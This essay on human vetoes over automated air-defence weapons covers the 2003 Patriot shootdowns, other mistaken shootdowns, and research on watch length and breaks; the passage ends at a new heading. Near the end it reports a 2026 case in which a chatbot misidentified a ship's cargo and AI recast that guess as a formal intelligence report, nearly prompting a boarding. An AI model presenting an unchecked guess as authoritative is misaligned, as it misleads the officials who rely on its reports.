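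## What happened when Patriot crews could veto in 2003?

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews shot down two allied jets and killed three airmen. In principle, people could have stopped both engagements. According to the published findings, the crews were looking at their screens and believed what the computer showed them, so the case is better evidence about trust, training and design than about attention fading on a long watch.

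### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted up to 40 American Patriot fire units in the war and 22 more from four allied countries. The units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In 30 days they engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile. The board found that crews ran the system largely automatically, which made sense for a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

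Some Patriot crews already knew that the computer made mistakes. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes what a Dallas television crew saw while living with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion. The radar screens showed missiles that did not exist, and sometimes showed friendly aircraft as missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had seen false tracks earlier, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody had warned the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Crews could not practise handling false tracks because Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them.

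### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. Kuwaiti time, two RAF Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base, and the second had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but got no reply. They fired, and their missile instantly killed the pilot and navigator of one of the Tornados.

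The RAF's board of inquiry estimated that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire (British Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different things, such as the time until the supposed missile would arrive and the time left to fire at it. The board's estimate deserves more weight because the board had the jet's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, while Hawley mentions the ten seconds in passing.

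A minute would have been enough to consult someone else about the track, but the crew could reach few people. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could contact battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they saw less of the air picture than other units. The battery could send encrypted identification challenges but lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's airmen did not know that their transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power.

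The computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile because the jet's descent towards its base met criteria broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world. The board thought criteria based on the known Iraqi threat would have been much tighter. It also concluded that waiting would probably have saved the jet, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had fully met the Army's training standard, which emphasised generic threats over recognising false alarms.

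It isn't clear whether the crew failed to veto the engagement or actively approved it. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), an MIT student project, reports a belief that both shootdowns happened in automatic mode, and Hawley blames the Army's reliance on that mode for both. But the RAF board wrote that the crew launched the missile, which sounds more like semi-automatic mode. (The board calls the battery "autonomous" because it was working apart from its headquarters.) In either mode, the crew examined the track, made a check and concluded that they were under attack.

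The American inquiry put more of the blame on the jet. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the mistake to the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that a working encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement, but it listed eight contributory factors, five of which involved Patriot. The British account is more useful because any transponder can fail, and the other safeguards have to work when one does.

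### The F-16, 25 March

Next, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot took it for an enemy missile site and fired at it, damaging the radar but hurting nobody. Bertuccelli dates this to 25 March, while the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* gives 24 March and describes the battery as preparing to fire. The Defense Science Board's summary doesn't cover what the battery's crew saw or intended, so the incident isn't evidence for or against the veto. It does show that pilots, like Patriot crews, could mistake a friend for an enemy because of an electronic signal.

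### Launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. A launcher on standby can't fire, so a battery could stay in automatic mode without engaging anything until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a "second look" before each shot.

With its launchers on standby, a Patriot battery in automatic mode would hold fire until someone acted, instead of firing unless someone intervened. This was much as if a human were in the loop. But the battery could fire once an officer ordered the launchers off standby, and nobody had to confirm a target before giving that order. An officer who meant only to prepare for an engagement could start one by accident.

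### The F/A-18, 2 April

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back to their aircraft carrier from a mission near Karbala. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi ballistic missile to its battalion's command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the troops under its protection. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command's investigators concluded that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

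Riggs's unnamed sources say the symbol on the screens of the second battery, known as Echo, was unlike any false track the crew had seen. It came with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's position, and it indicated that several batteries were tracking the same object. The sources add that intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads in that area.

The tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement at the command centre, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries under the command centre were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either didn't know or forgot in the rush. The first available launcher fired at once, and two missiles destroyed White's jet and killed him.

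The standby rule failed because the director didn't realise that the order would skip the second look the rule was meant to provide. Nobody in these accounts was drowsy, and a more alert director who was equally mistaken about the system's mode would have given the same order.

Investigators disagree about what was on the screen. In Hawley's account, radar interference had produced a false missile track. Each Patriot interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears its target, and this one found the F/A-18 where the missile should have been. According to Central Command, operators mistook the jet itself for a missile. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the MIT scientist Theodore Postol suggested that neighbouring batteries picked up each other's radar signals and that the system then matched the resulting false targets to real aircraft. The battalion's data recorders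 weren't working, according to Riggs, so the question may never have a firm answer.

Whether the crew could have caught the error depends partly on what the track was. Their display of its flight data would have shown whether it was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but Riggs's sources say the Patriot missiles launched before anyone could check it. If the track was a mislabelled jet, a few seconds of checking would probably have exposed the mistake. If it was an artefact of interference, it might have shown a missile's speed, and checking would have made the crew more certain that it was a missile.

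Interference would also explain why agreement between the batteries was poor evidence of a real missile. Suppose each of two radars has a 1% chance of producing a false missile track at a given moment. Both will produce one together once in 10,000 such moments if the errors are independent, but almost once in 100 if a single source of interference causes both. The operators apparently treated the reports as independent, and they would have seen nothing on their screens to suggest otherwise.

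The crew could still have aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley reports that an Army board thought there was enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight, and Central Command decided against disciplinary action. A republished NBC News story, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, gives each side some support. It quotes Central Command's finding that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", but in it White's father also relays that the missiles hit less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. In that time the director would have had to realise that the order had started an engagement, and then find a reason to think the engagement was wrong.

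### The battery that held fire

About 100 miles further south, another battery's screens showed White's wingman first as an unknown aircraft, then as a ballistic missile. The battery had orders to fire, but its officers had more time because they were further from the front. According to Riggs's sources, they waited, examined the flight data and didn't shoot, and the wingman got home.

The next day Echo's radar showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and the battery had lost contact with its command centre. Its officers had the authority to fire but no longer trusted the system, so they did not fire. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

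These stories rest on anonymous accounts from one reporter, but if accurate, they are the best evidence from the war that a Patriot crew could refuse a wrong engagement. In both cases, people overruled the computer within about a day of failing to do so, with the same equipment and the same Army training system. The southern battery had more time and used it to look at independent information, while Echo's crew had just learned how badly the system could fail.

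### Two engagements in 11

Hawley's reports for the Army count 11 engagements by American Patriot units. Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles and the other two were against the allied jets, an error rate of 18%. (Hawley's 2017 account loosely describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements.) *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a short article on a *60 Minutes* investigation, counts three attacks on friendly targets in 12 uses. The extra case is almost certainly the F-16. The Defense Science Board also counts three "fratricide incidents", but makes clear that the aircraft fired in the third, so two in 11 is the right figure for Patriot's own shots.

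The figure is a weak guide to the long-run rate because there were so few engagements. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The rate per friendly flight is far lower, at two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. Not every sortie passed within range of a Patriot, but the contrast is real. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very small chance of misidentifying each aircraft can make a large share of the shots wrong.

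Neither number measures how well crews used the veto. Measuring that would require knowing how many wrong engagements the system began or proposed, and how many of these the crews stopped. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks in the war. Some would never have led to a launch because the supposed missile wasn't threatening anything, but crews clearly held fire on others. Nobody has published a count of successful vetoes to compare with the shootdowns, where the veto failed.

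### Hawley's diagnosis

In a 2004 message about a day of boredom and a minute of panic, General Vane asked for help establishing vigilance "at the proper time". Vane also complained that crews showed a "lack of cognizance" of what was on their displays and an "absolute trust in automation". The Army Research Laboratory responded with the Patriot Vigilance project. Laboratory staff spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train.

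Despite the project's name, their explanation is mostly about trust and preparation. It begins in 1984, when Patriot entered service and the Army advised units not to use automatic mode because its logic handled ambiguous tracks poorly. After the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles persuaded the Army to rely on that mode. Tests kept showing that the computer misclassified tracks, but neither the training courses nor the crews' procedures covered the problem. Designers expected operators to compensate for it, but nobody tested whether they could.

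The Army cut the training and experience level of its Patriot crews. Soldiers practised drills until they could perform them smoothly, and passing the drills qualified them for duty. The Army's board of inquiry criticised this emphasis on "rote drills" over judgement, and called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to so limited a standard. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley writes that soldiers need several years of full-time work just to become competent at such a job, and that the Army's personnel system seldom left them in one post that long.

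Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) explain why in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. They argue that a human controls a firing decision only if the decision rests on "conscious problem solving", which rules out uncritically accepting the machine's recommendation.

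This description fits the Tornado case well. The crew checked for a transponder reply, but the computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for identifying hostile missiles, so repeating the test told them nothing new. The description fits the F/A-18 case less well. A fully automated battery with its launchers ready would have fired without waiting for the tactical director, but in this case the director's order released the missiles.

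Hawley had a stake in this diagnosis, having warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. A senior technical investigator later told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". That overstates it, and Hawley writes only that specialists can foresee the kinds of error people will make, not when or how often. But other investigators reached similar conclusions. The RAF board blamed doctrine and training, the Army's board blamed drills, and the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over engagements.

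Training and culture can't fully explain the shootdowns, because crews across the American force had much the same preparation and most of them shot down no friendly aircraft. More local problems set the two fatal engagements apart: a dead transponder and missing codes in one, and a convincing false track and a misunderstood order in the other.

### Weighing the causes

| Cause | Tornado | F/A-18 | Could closer attention have made up for it? |
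|---|---|---|---|
| Computer's classification | Criteria too broad | False or mislabelled missile track | Only if someone doubted the label |
| Identification signals | Transponder fault, missing codes | Little bearing if the track was not the jet | No |
| Communications | Weak link to headquarters | Good enough to spread the same error | Partly, by asking for other evidence |
| Operating procedure | Rules allowed fire in self-defence | Readiness order released an automatic launch | Only if someone remembered the mode |
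| Training | Little practice with false alarms | No way to reproduce false tracks | No |

The missing identification signal is the clearest single cause of the Tornado shootdown, since the RAF board found that a reply would have prevented the engagement. Poor communications come next, because the crew had time to use more information if they had received it. In the F/A-18 case, by contrast, communication between units made the error more persuasive. The misunderstood readiness order was decisive, although a director who believed the aircraft was a missile might well have ordered a launch a few seconds later anyway.

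Nor was it obviously foolish to believe in the missile. Bertuccelli estimated that failing to fire at a real one could cost thousands of lives and that shooting down a friendly aircraft would cost fewer than ten. Take a milder case, in which the missile would kill 100 people and the jet carries one. Suppose the crew also knew that two of every 11 engagements were wrong. The rule for minimising harm sets the threshold for a veto at

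β = (9 ÷ 2) × (100 ÷ 1) = 450

so the crew should have held fire only on evidence 450 times as likely to come from a wrong engagement as from a sound one. General scepticism doesn't supply evidence that strong. A reliable speed reading might, which is why a quick check of the flight data was worth more than an instruction to distrust the machine.

Very little of this directly concerns vigilance. The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls, in identification signals, shared awareness of the air picture, and the way Patriot operated and displayed information. None of them was a lapse of attention. Both crews noticed the symbol on the screen and responded to it. In the five steps of a veto, they were attending but did not notice that anything was wrong with the track, so they never reached the decision to overrule the computer.

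Fatigue may still have played a part. Both shootdowns happened in the middle of the night, and neither the RAF board's published summary nor the Defense Science Board's gives the crews' hours on duty. The Tornado met the criteria for a missile only when it began to descend. If the radar had been tracking it before then, a tired crew might have missed the earlier level flight, which could have suggested it was a jet. This is speculation, and the RAF board attributed the crew's poor picture of the airspace to missing equipment.

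The 2003 shootdowns show that attention isn't enough to prevent mistaken shootdowns, because several alert people looked at the same track and agreed on the wrong answer. They don't show that vigilance limits are harmless, since they happened in the opening weeks of a war, when crews expected chemical attack and false alarms kept them busy. A battery in its fifth quiet month would be a better test of whether those limits matter.

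### What the Army changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force required its authorisation for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. The Patriot units launched no more missiles in the war, but they also faced no more ballistic missiles, so the war did not test how the delay would have affected their defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

The Army also replaced the standby practice with a setting called Weapon Safe. Hawley explains in the Armed Forces Journal that operators using it must explicitly consent to each engagement. This fixes the fault that killed White by separating getting ready to fire from deciding to fire. It would have been less likely to save the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down believed they were defending themselves and would presumably have consented.

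The Army also tried to make crews less isolated. It no longer considered two people in a van enough to run an engagement, so it tried out a larger fire coordination centre at battalion level, modelled on the command rooms of Navy cruisers. In 2006 it tested this arrangement along with new software. Hawley, whose team took part, reported that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", and that the unit had completed its training events without reaching the required performance.

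The RAF's commander recommended that every aircraft confirm its identification signal with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of transponder failure. Both measures aim to catch identification failures before they reach a Patriot screen. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, supports this approach more generally, arguing that human control over the trigger pull alone won't adequately protect civilians from autonomous weapons.

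Training changed less than equipment. Courses now include incidents like those of 2003 and teach soldiers to question the computer's classifications. Hawley considers the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong perhaps the most important change. Units can also get extra simulators. But Hawley's team had wanted the Army to rebuild the courses around hard cases with expert coaching, and by 2011 the Army had made little progress on this. In 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were not substantially longer, that soldiers still left the job before becoming proficient, and that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

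Patriot crews still wait for attacks much as they did in 2003. In 2025 General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the crews who defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles. The War Zone quotes him asking listeners to imagine being a tactical director of 25 or 26 who has spent years of repeated deployments preparing for an attack that might come any day. A tactical director also gave the readiness order in 2003.

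## What do other military false alarms and mistaken shootdowns show?

Other cases support the lesson of 2003 that an alert crew can still shoot at the wrong aircraft. In the best-documented cases, people noticed the aircraft but misidentified it, usually during combat or while expecting it. But these crews were in the loop, because a person had to authorise the first shot. None of the cases directly tests whether a supervisor can veto a weapon that is about to fire after weeks of quiet.

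### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air passenger jet took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis air defence system can fire automatically, but that day the captain had to authorise the missiles.

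The crew believed an F-14 fighter was diving towards them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found from the ship's recordings that the aircraft had climbed steadily and that Aegis had measured this correctly. Sailors still told the captain it was descending. One operator had also picked up a military identification code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. An officer warned that the track might be a commercial flight, but the other reports pointed to an attack. The captain had a little under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, while also running the gun battle.

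Unlike the Patriot crews, who trusted a computer's error, the Vincennes crew misread correct data. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data. The investigators suspected that stress and earlier warnings about F-14s had led the sailors to interpret what they saw as the attack they expected. So a person in the loop can introduce an error. A display that clearly showed whether the aircraft was climbing might have saved the airliner, but telling the crew to distrust the computer wouldn't have.

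### Flight 752

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and expected retaliation. That morning, an Iranian air defence crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after take-off, killing 176 people. According to EurAsian Times, Iran mistook the airliner for an American cruise missile. Binnie's *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* reports the Iranian aviation authority's initial finding that the crew's Tor-M1 missile system was misaligned by 107°. A jet leaving Tehran therefore seemed to be coming from a different direction.

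According to Iran, the operator reported the target, couldn't reach the command post, and fired without the required approval. A Revolutionary Guard commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. That is too short to try calling again, but perhaps long enough to check the aircraft's height. The misalignment affected only the aircraft's bearing, and a steady climb is unusual for a cruise missile. The ten-second figure is somewhat suspect, though, because it came from the force that fired, and Canadian investigators later complained that Iran had left much of the episode unexplained.

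### The USS Gettysburg

The Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, fired at two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024 as they returned to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The watch had been busy because the carrier's group had launched its first strikes on Yemen's Houthi forces hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The captain mistook the jets for more Houthi drones or missiles and decided to shoot.

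Nearly everything that could have corrected this belief was working badly. TWZ describes faults in the system that identifies friendly aircraft. The sailors on watch did not know about these faults, so they had no reason to discount a missing friendly signal. A radar plane overhead had trouble with its radar, and the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the engagements so that a helicopter could land. Air Force Times (2025) adds that the data link between ships and aircraft had failed for about three hours that evening, and that observers on the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

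The Navy also blamed the crew. According to Breaking Defense (2025), investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology and failing to voice concerns, and called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", roughly the duty to speak up when a superior is about to make a mistake. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group.

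The second missile comes closer to a test of the veto, because the ship had already begun firing at friendly jets and somebody had to intervene to stop it. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", and TWZ reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report. The two launches came within about a minute of each other, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second. Still, people had the information by then, and the delay would have mattered if the ship had kept shooting. It had targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

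### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Investigators have published much less about the latest shootdowns. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, early in the war with Iran, and all six airmen survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said Kuwaiti air defences shot them down during a battle that included Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* summarises later reports suggesting that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired at them while responding to drones. If so, the case did not involve supervising an automated battery.

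An American F-16 was lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, again after drone and missile attacks. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the military attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The investigation is still under way, so nobody outside it can say which step failed.

In April 2026 Russia acknowledged that its air defences had hit an Azerbaijani airliner in December 2024, as B92's *Kremlin admits catastrophe* (2026) reports. The crash killed 38 people. It isn't publicly clear whether the air-defence crew authorised the shot or failed to stop it. Armada International's *Someone had Blundered* suggests that Russian jamming, a standard defence against drones, may have cut off the airliner's satellite navigation, and that false signals may have made it broadcast the wrong position.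 If so, the defenders had corrupted some of the data they could have used to identify it.

The only shootdown far from any fighting took place in Texas on 26 February 2026, when the US military used a laser to destroy a "seemingly threatening" drone near the Mexican border. The drone belonged to the border agency (Funk and Toropin, 2026), which had not told the Pentagon about the flight (DroneXL, 2026). The military had noticed the drone but did not know whose it was, and firing on it sounds like a deliberate human decision. Even a more alert operator would have needed the border agency to identify the drone.

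Two airliners that had just left commercial airports were mistaken for weapons, which is awkward for the common view that autonomous weapons are safe in the air. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Army Ranger's argument against taking humans out of decisions to kill, contrasts the chaos of ground combat with a sky that is "low-clutter, structured, and predictable". Ramos's own experience resembles what happened to the air defence crews. In Afghanistan in 2009, intercepted radio traffic, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an approaching enemy, so Ramos authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded.

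### Two errors that people caught

Stanislav Petrov was on night duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when its computer reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Soviet forces were already on alert, and Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) recounts that they had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board three weeks earlier and feared retaliation. A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, so Petrov had several minutes to decide what to report, but any missiles were still too far away for ground radars to detect. He judged the warning false because he distrusted the new satellite system and reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and the radars later detected nothing.

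Of all these people, Petrov had the job most like a weapons supervisor's on a quiet night. But a siren alerted him, so his case shows that a person can understand and overrule a rare error, not that a person will notice one unprompted. Petrov later put the odds that he had been right at about even, so another officer could reasonably have reported an attack.

The other catch came in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it carried parts for a nuclear weapon. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst had given a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The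 analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, so readers saw a familiar format instead of a chatbot's guess. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air before officials re-examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

Nobody has published how long that took, but a cargo ship is slow and the officials evidently had time to go back to the original material. It is less clear what made them check, and Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that the reporting doesn't establish exactly how they found the error. If they found it because someone happened to be curious, that is little evidence that officials would catch the next false report.

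| Case | Who had to act | The watch | Time to decide | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Captain authorised fire | Busy | Under 4 minutes | Understanding correct data |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Operator fired without required approval | On alert | 10 seconds, by Iran's account | Understanding; no contact with command |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Captain authorised fire | Busy | About a minute to stop the second launch | Understanding, then stopping |
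| Texas drone, 2026 | Apparently a person authorised fire | Away from any war | Not published | Understanding; no notice of the flight |
| Petrov, 1983 | Officer had to report an attack | Quiet but tense | Several minutes | Nothing; caught |
| Cargo report, 2026 | Commanders had to order the boarding | Wartime | Not published; probably hours | First readers believed it; caught late |

In both false alarms that were caught, people had minutes or more to decide, and someone could check the warning against something other than the system's own conclusion. Those conditions help, but they aren't enough. The captain of the Vincennes had nearly as much time as Petrov, and his ship had accurate data, but he still shot down an airliner.

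### Patriot and Aegis

People who argue that crews can supervise automation well often cite Aegis. In *Army of None*, Scharre, a former Pentagon official, compares it with Patriot and finds that the important difference lies more in the people than in the computers. Aegis crews write rules, called doctrine statements, that determine which tracks the system engages and when it needs human approval first. The settings range from manual control to a mode in which the ship fires at anything that fits the rules unless someone stops it. A crew that has written and tested its own rules should have a better idea of what the system is about to do than a Patriot crew that had learned to trust it. After the Vincennes disaster, the Navy funded years of research on how teams make decisions under stress and used it to redesign training and displays.

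The comparison between Aegis and Patriot is imperfect because a cruiser's command centre holds many more people than a Patriot van, and they live and train together. Aegis ships also fired at few real threats between 1988 and the start of the Houthi attacks in 2023, so their good record in those years is weak evidence. Air Force Times counts more than 200 attempted Houthi attacks on the Navy after October 2023. One mistaken shootdown and one near miss against that total looks better than Patriot's two wrong engagements in 11, although an attempted attack is not the same as an engagement.

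The Gettysburg shows how a crew can lose this advantage. Its crew had trained too little with the carrier's group, and nobody on watch knew that the identification system had failed, so knowing the firing rules didn't help. Navy officers told TWZ that the identification problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis and begun 15 training initiatives. A weaker version of Scharre's argument still holds. Crews can supervise a complicated weapon better if they understand it, but a navy has to keep renewing that understanding.

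Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts are more pessimistic. For *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined notorious failures, including the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns and flight 752. They argue that decades of automation have left operators with a minimal role in specific decisions to use force, because operators often don't understand how the system picks targets, lack an adequate picture of the situation, or don't have time to question the system. The cases above only partly fit that description. The Vincennes fits it worst, because its captain had a large role and used it badly. Because Bode and Watts chose famous disasters, their evidence is also more useful for understanding how supervision fails than for estimating how often it does.

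### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

The same bias affects the whole public record. A mistaken shootdown leaves wreckage and usually leads to an inquiry, but when a crew correctly holds fire, there may be nothing to investigate. The Gettysburg spared a third jet, but the public knows this only because the ship had fired at two others. Petrov's decision stayed secret for years, and the cargo report came out through four anonymous sources.

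Suppose an air force has acknowledged five wrong engagements. Its crews might have stopped another five, which would be half of the machine's errors, or 495, which would be 99%. The published record would look the same either way, so we can't infer from these disasters that vetoes usually fail, just as we can't infer from Petrov's case that they usually work.

The record probably under-represents quiet watches too. Commanders free their crews to shoot when they expect an attack, so mistaken shootdowns cluster when crews are busy or afraid. On a quiet watch, a supervisor's lapse does no visible harm if the weapon makes no mistake during it. The lack of a famous case in which a bored supervisor missed an error is therefore weak evidence that boredom is harmless. Even a full inquiry may struggle to establish whether an operator looked away or looked and believed the label, and the Navy redacted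 many of its conclusions about the Gettysburg.

CNA wants UN talks on autonomous weapons to focus on reducing mistaken attacks rather than on procedures for human control. That would require armed forces to publish records of the engagements people stopped as well as the ones that went wrong. Even then, it would be hard to tell how many of the stopped engagements would have been mistakes, because a crew that holds fire on a doubtful track may never learn what it was.

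## Can shorter watches, rotation and a second operator keep the veto reliable?

Trials provide fairly good evidence that breaks, shorter watches and better sleep schedules help a supervisor stay alert, but these measures do little to keep an alert supervisor from believing a wrong label. A second operator could help with both problems, but in several experiments two people checking the same machine caught no more errors than one. Misplaced trust is harder to fix than lapses in alertness. The most promising remedies are to give supervisors information from outside the system that made the mistake and practice with the kinds of mistakes it makes.

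### Watch length

The US Navy ordered fixed watch hours after two destroyers, the Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain, had collisions in the summer of 2017 that killed 17 sailors. According to *Navy Readiness* (2021), a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, sailors on watch on both bridges had slept little or not at all the night before. The Navy had found that rotating schedules, in which a sailor's watch moves to a different time each day, cause high fatigue and slow reactions, and it had recommended fixed hours since 2013. One fixed schedule, described by the Alaska Veterans Museum, is three hours on watch and nine off.

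The new schedules haven't given sailors enough sleep. GAO estimated from a 2020 survey that 14% of officers had slept seven hours or more a day on their last deployment, while 67% had slept five or less. In 2023 the Navy reported that sailors across the surface fleet averaged 5.25 hours, although its rules call for at least 7.5 hours to be available for sleep. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2023) adds that the departments running the ships' combat systems had more trouble than most managing fatigue because they were especially short of qualified sailors.

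Sleep also doesn't prevent the vigilance decrement. In laboratory studies reviewed by See, at least half of the decline happens within the first 15 minutes, long before a rested person gets tired. Some civilian services limit time at the screen much more tightly than armed forces do. British rules, for example, limit air traffic controllers to two hours of work without a break.

| Post | Usual time on watch | Decline in the nearest study |
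|---|---|---|
| Baggage screener | 20 minutes | None within an hour, except when bags came quickly |
| Air traffic controller (Britain) | Up to 2 hours without a break | Slower in the last half-hour of two |
| Ship's watch | 3 hours, on the new schedule | Slower by the end of four hours |
| Drone sensor operator | About 8 hours | Fewer targets found after 15 minutes |
| Patriot crew | 12 to 24 hours | NORAD operators slowed during a seven-hour midnight shift |

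The civilian limits are close to the times at which experienced people slowed down in these studies, while the Patriot shift is several times longer. However, a Patriot crew member doesn't watch the screen for the whole shift.

### Breaks and interruptions

Short breaks help people stay vigilant in the laboratory. See describes an inspection experiment in which people who took a five-minute break after half an hour missed an average of 9.9 defects in the next half-hour, compared with 44.1 for people who worked straight through. In another experiment, National Guard trainees at Fort Bliss watched a ring of 20 lamps for 90 minutes, looking for one that failed to light in its turn. Those who rested for ten minutes after every half-hour maintained nearly the same performance throughout, while the others' performance declined as usual.

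Even very short breaks can help, though they may not always be enough. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both missed signals and slowed responses. In a 2014 experiment that See reports, a one-minute break after 20 minutes partly restored people's ability to tell signals from non-signals, but a second break ten minutes later did not.

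Switching to different work about every half-hour prevents the decline in vigilance, as a rest does, so a crew could rotate between supervising the weapon and running communications if everyone has trained for both. Prendez reviewed 52 studies of ways to maintain vigilance and counts breaks and changes of task among the easiest to sustain in real jobs.

Experienced people may gain less from breaks. The breast-screening readers in England, for instance, had no decline in detection for a break to reverse.

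Rousing the operator with an alarm would be cheaper than bringing in a replacement. St. John and Risser tested this in 2007 and found that an alarm or a brief mental task cut missed targets by about 30%. But they triggered the interruption whenever someone missed a target, and at a real post nobody would know about the miss. French, Carretta and Flach (2011), in *Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task*, therefore tried interruptions at random times. Sixteen employees at an Air Force base watched two simulated street cameras for 45 minutes, and the interruptions made no significant difference. With so few participants, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. Sensors that detect when an operator has disengaged might time the alarms better. Another option is to give crews more to do during quiet periods.

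Caffeine is a simpler measure. In experiments on simulated sentry duty that See cites, 200 mg kept soldiers from slowing down over three hours and reduced their mistakes in telling friend from foe.

### Rotation and handover

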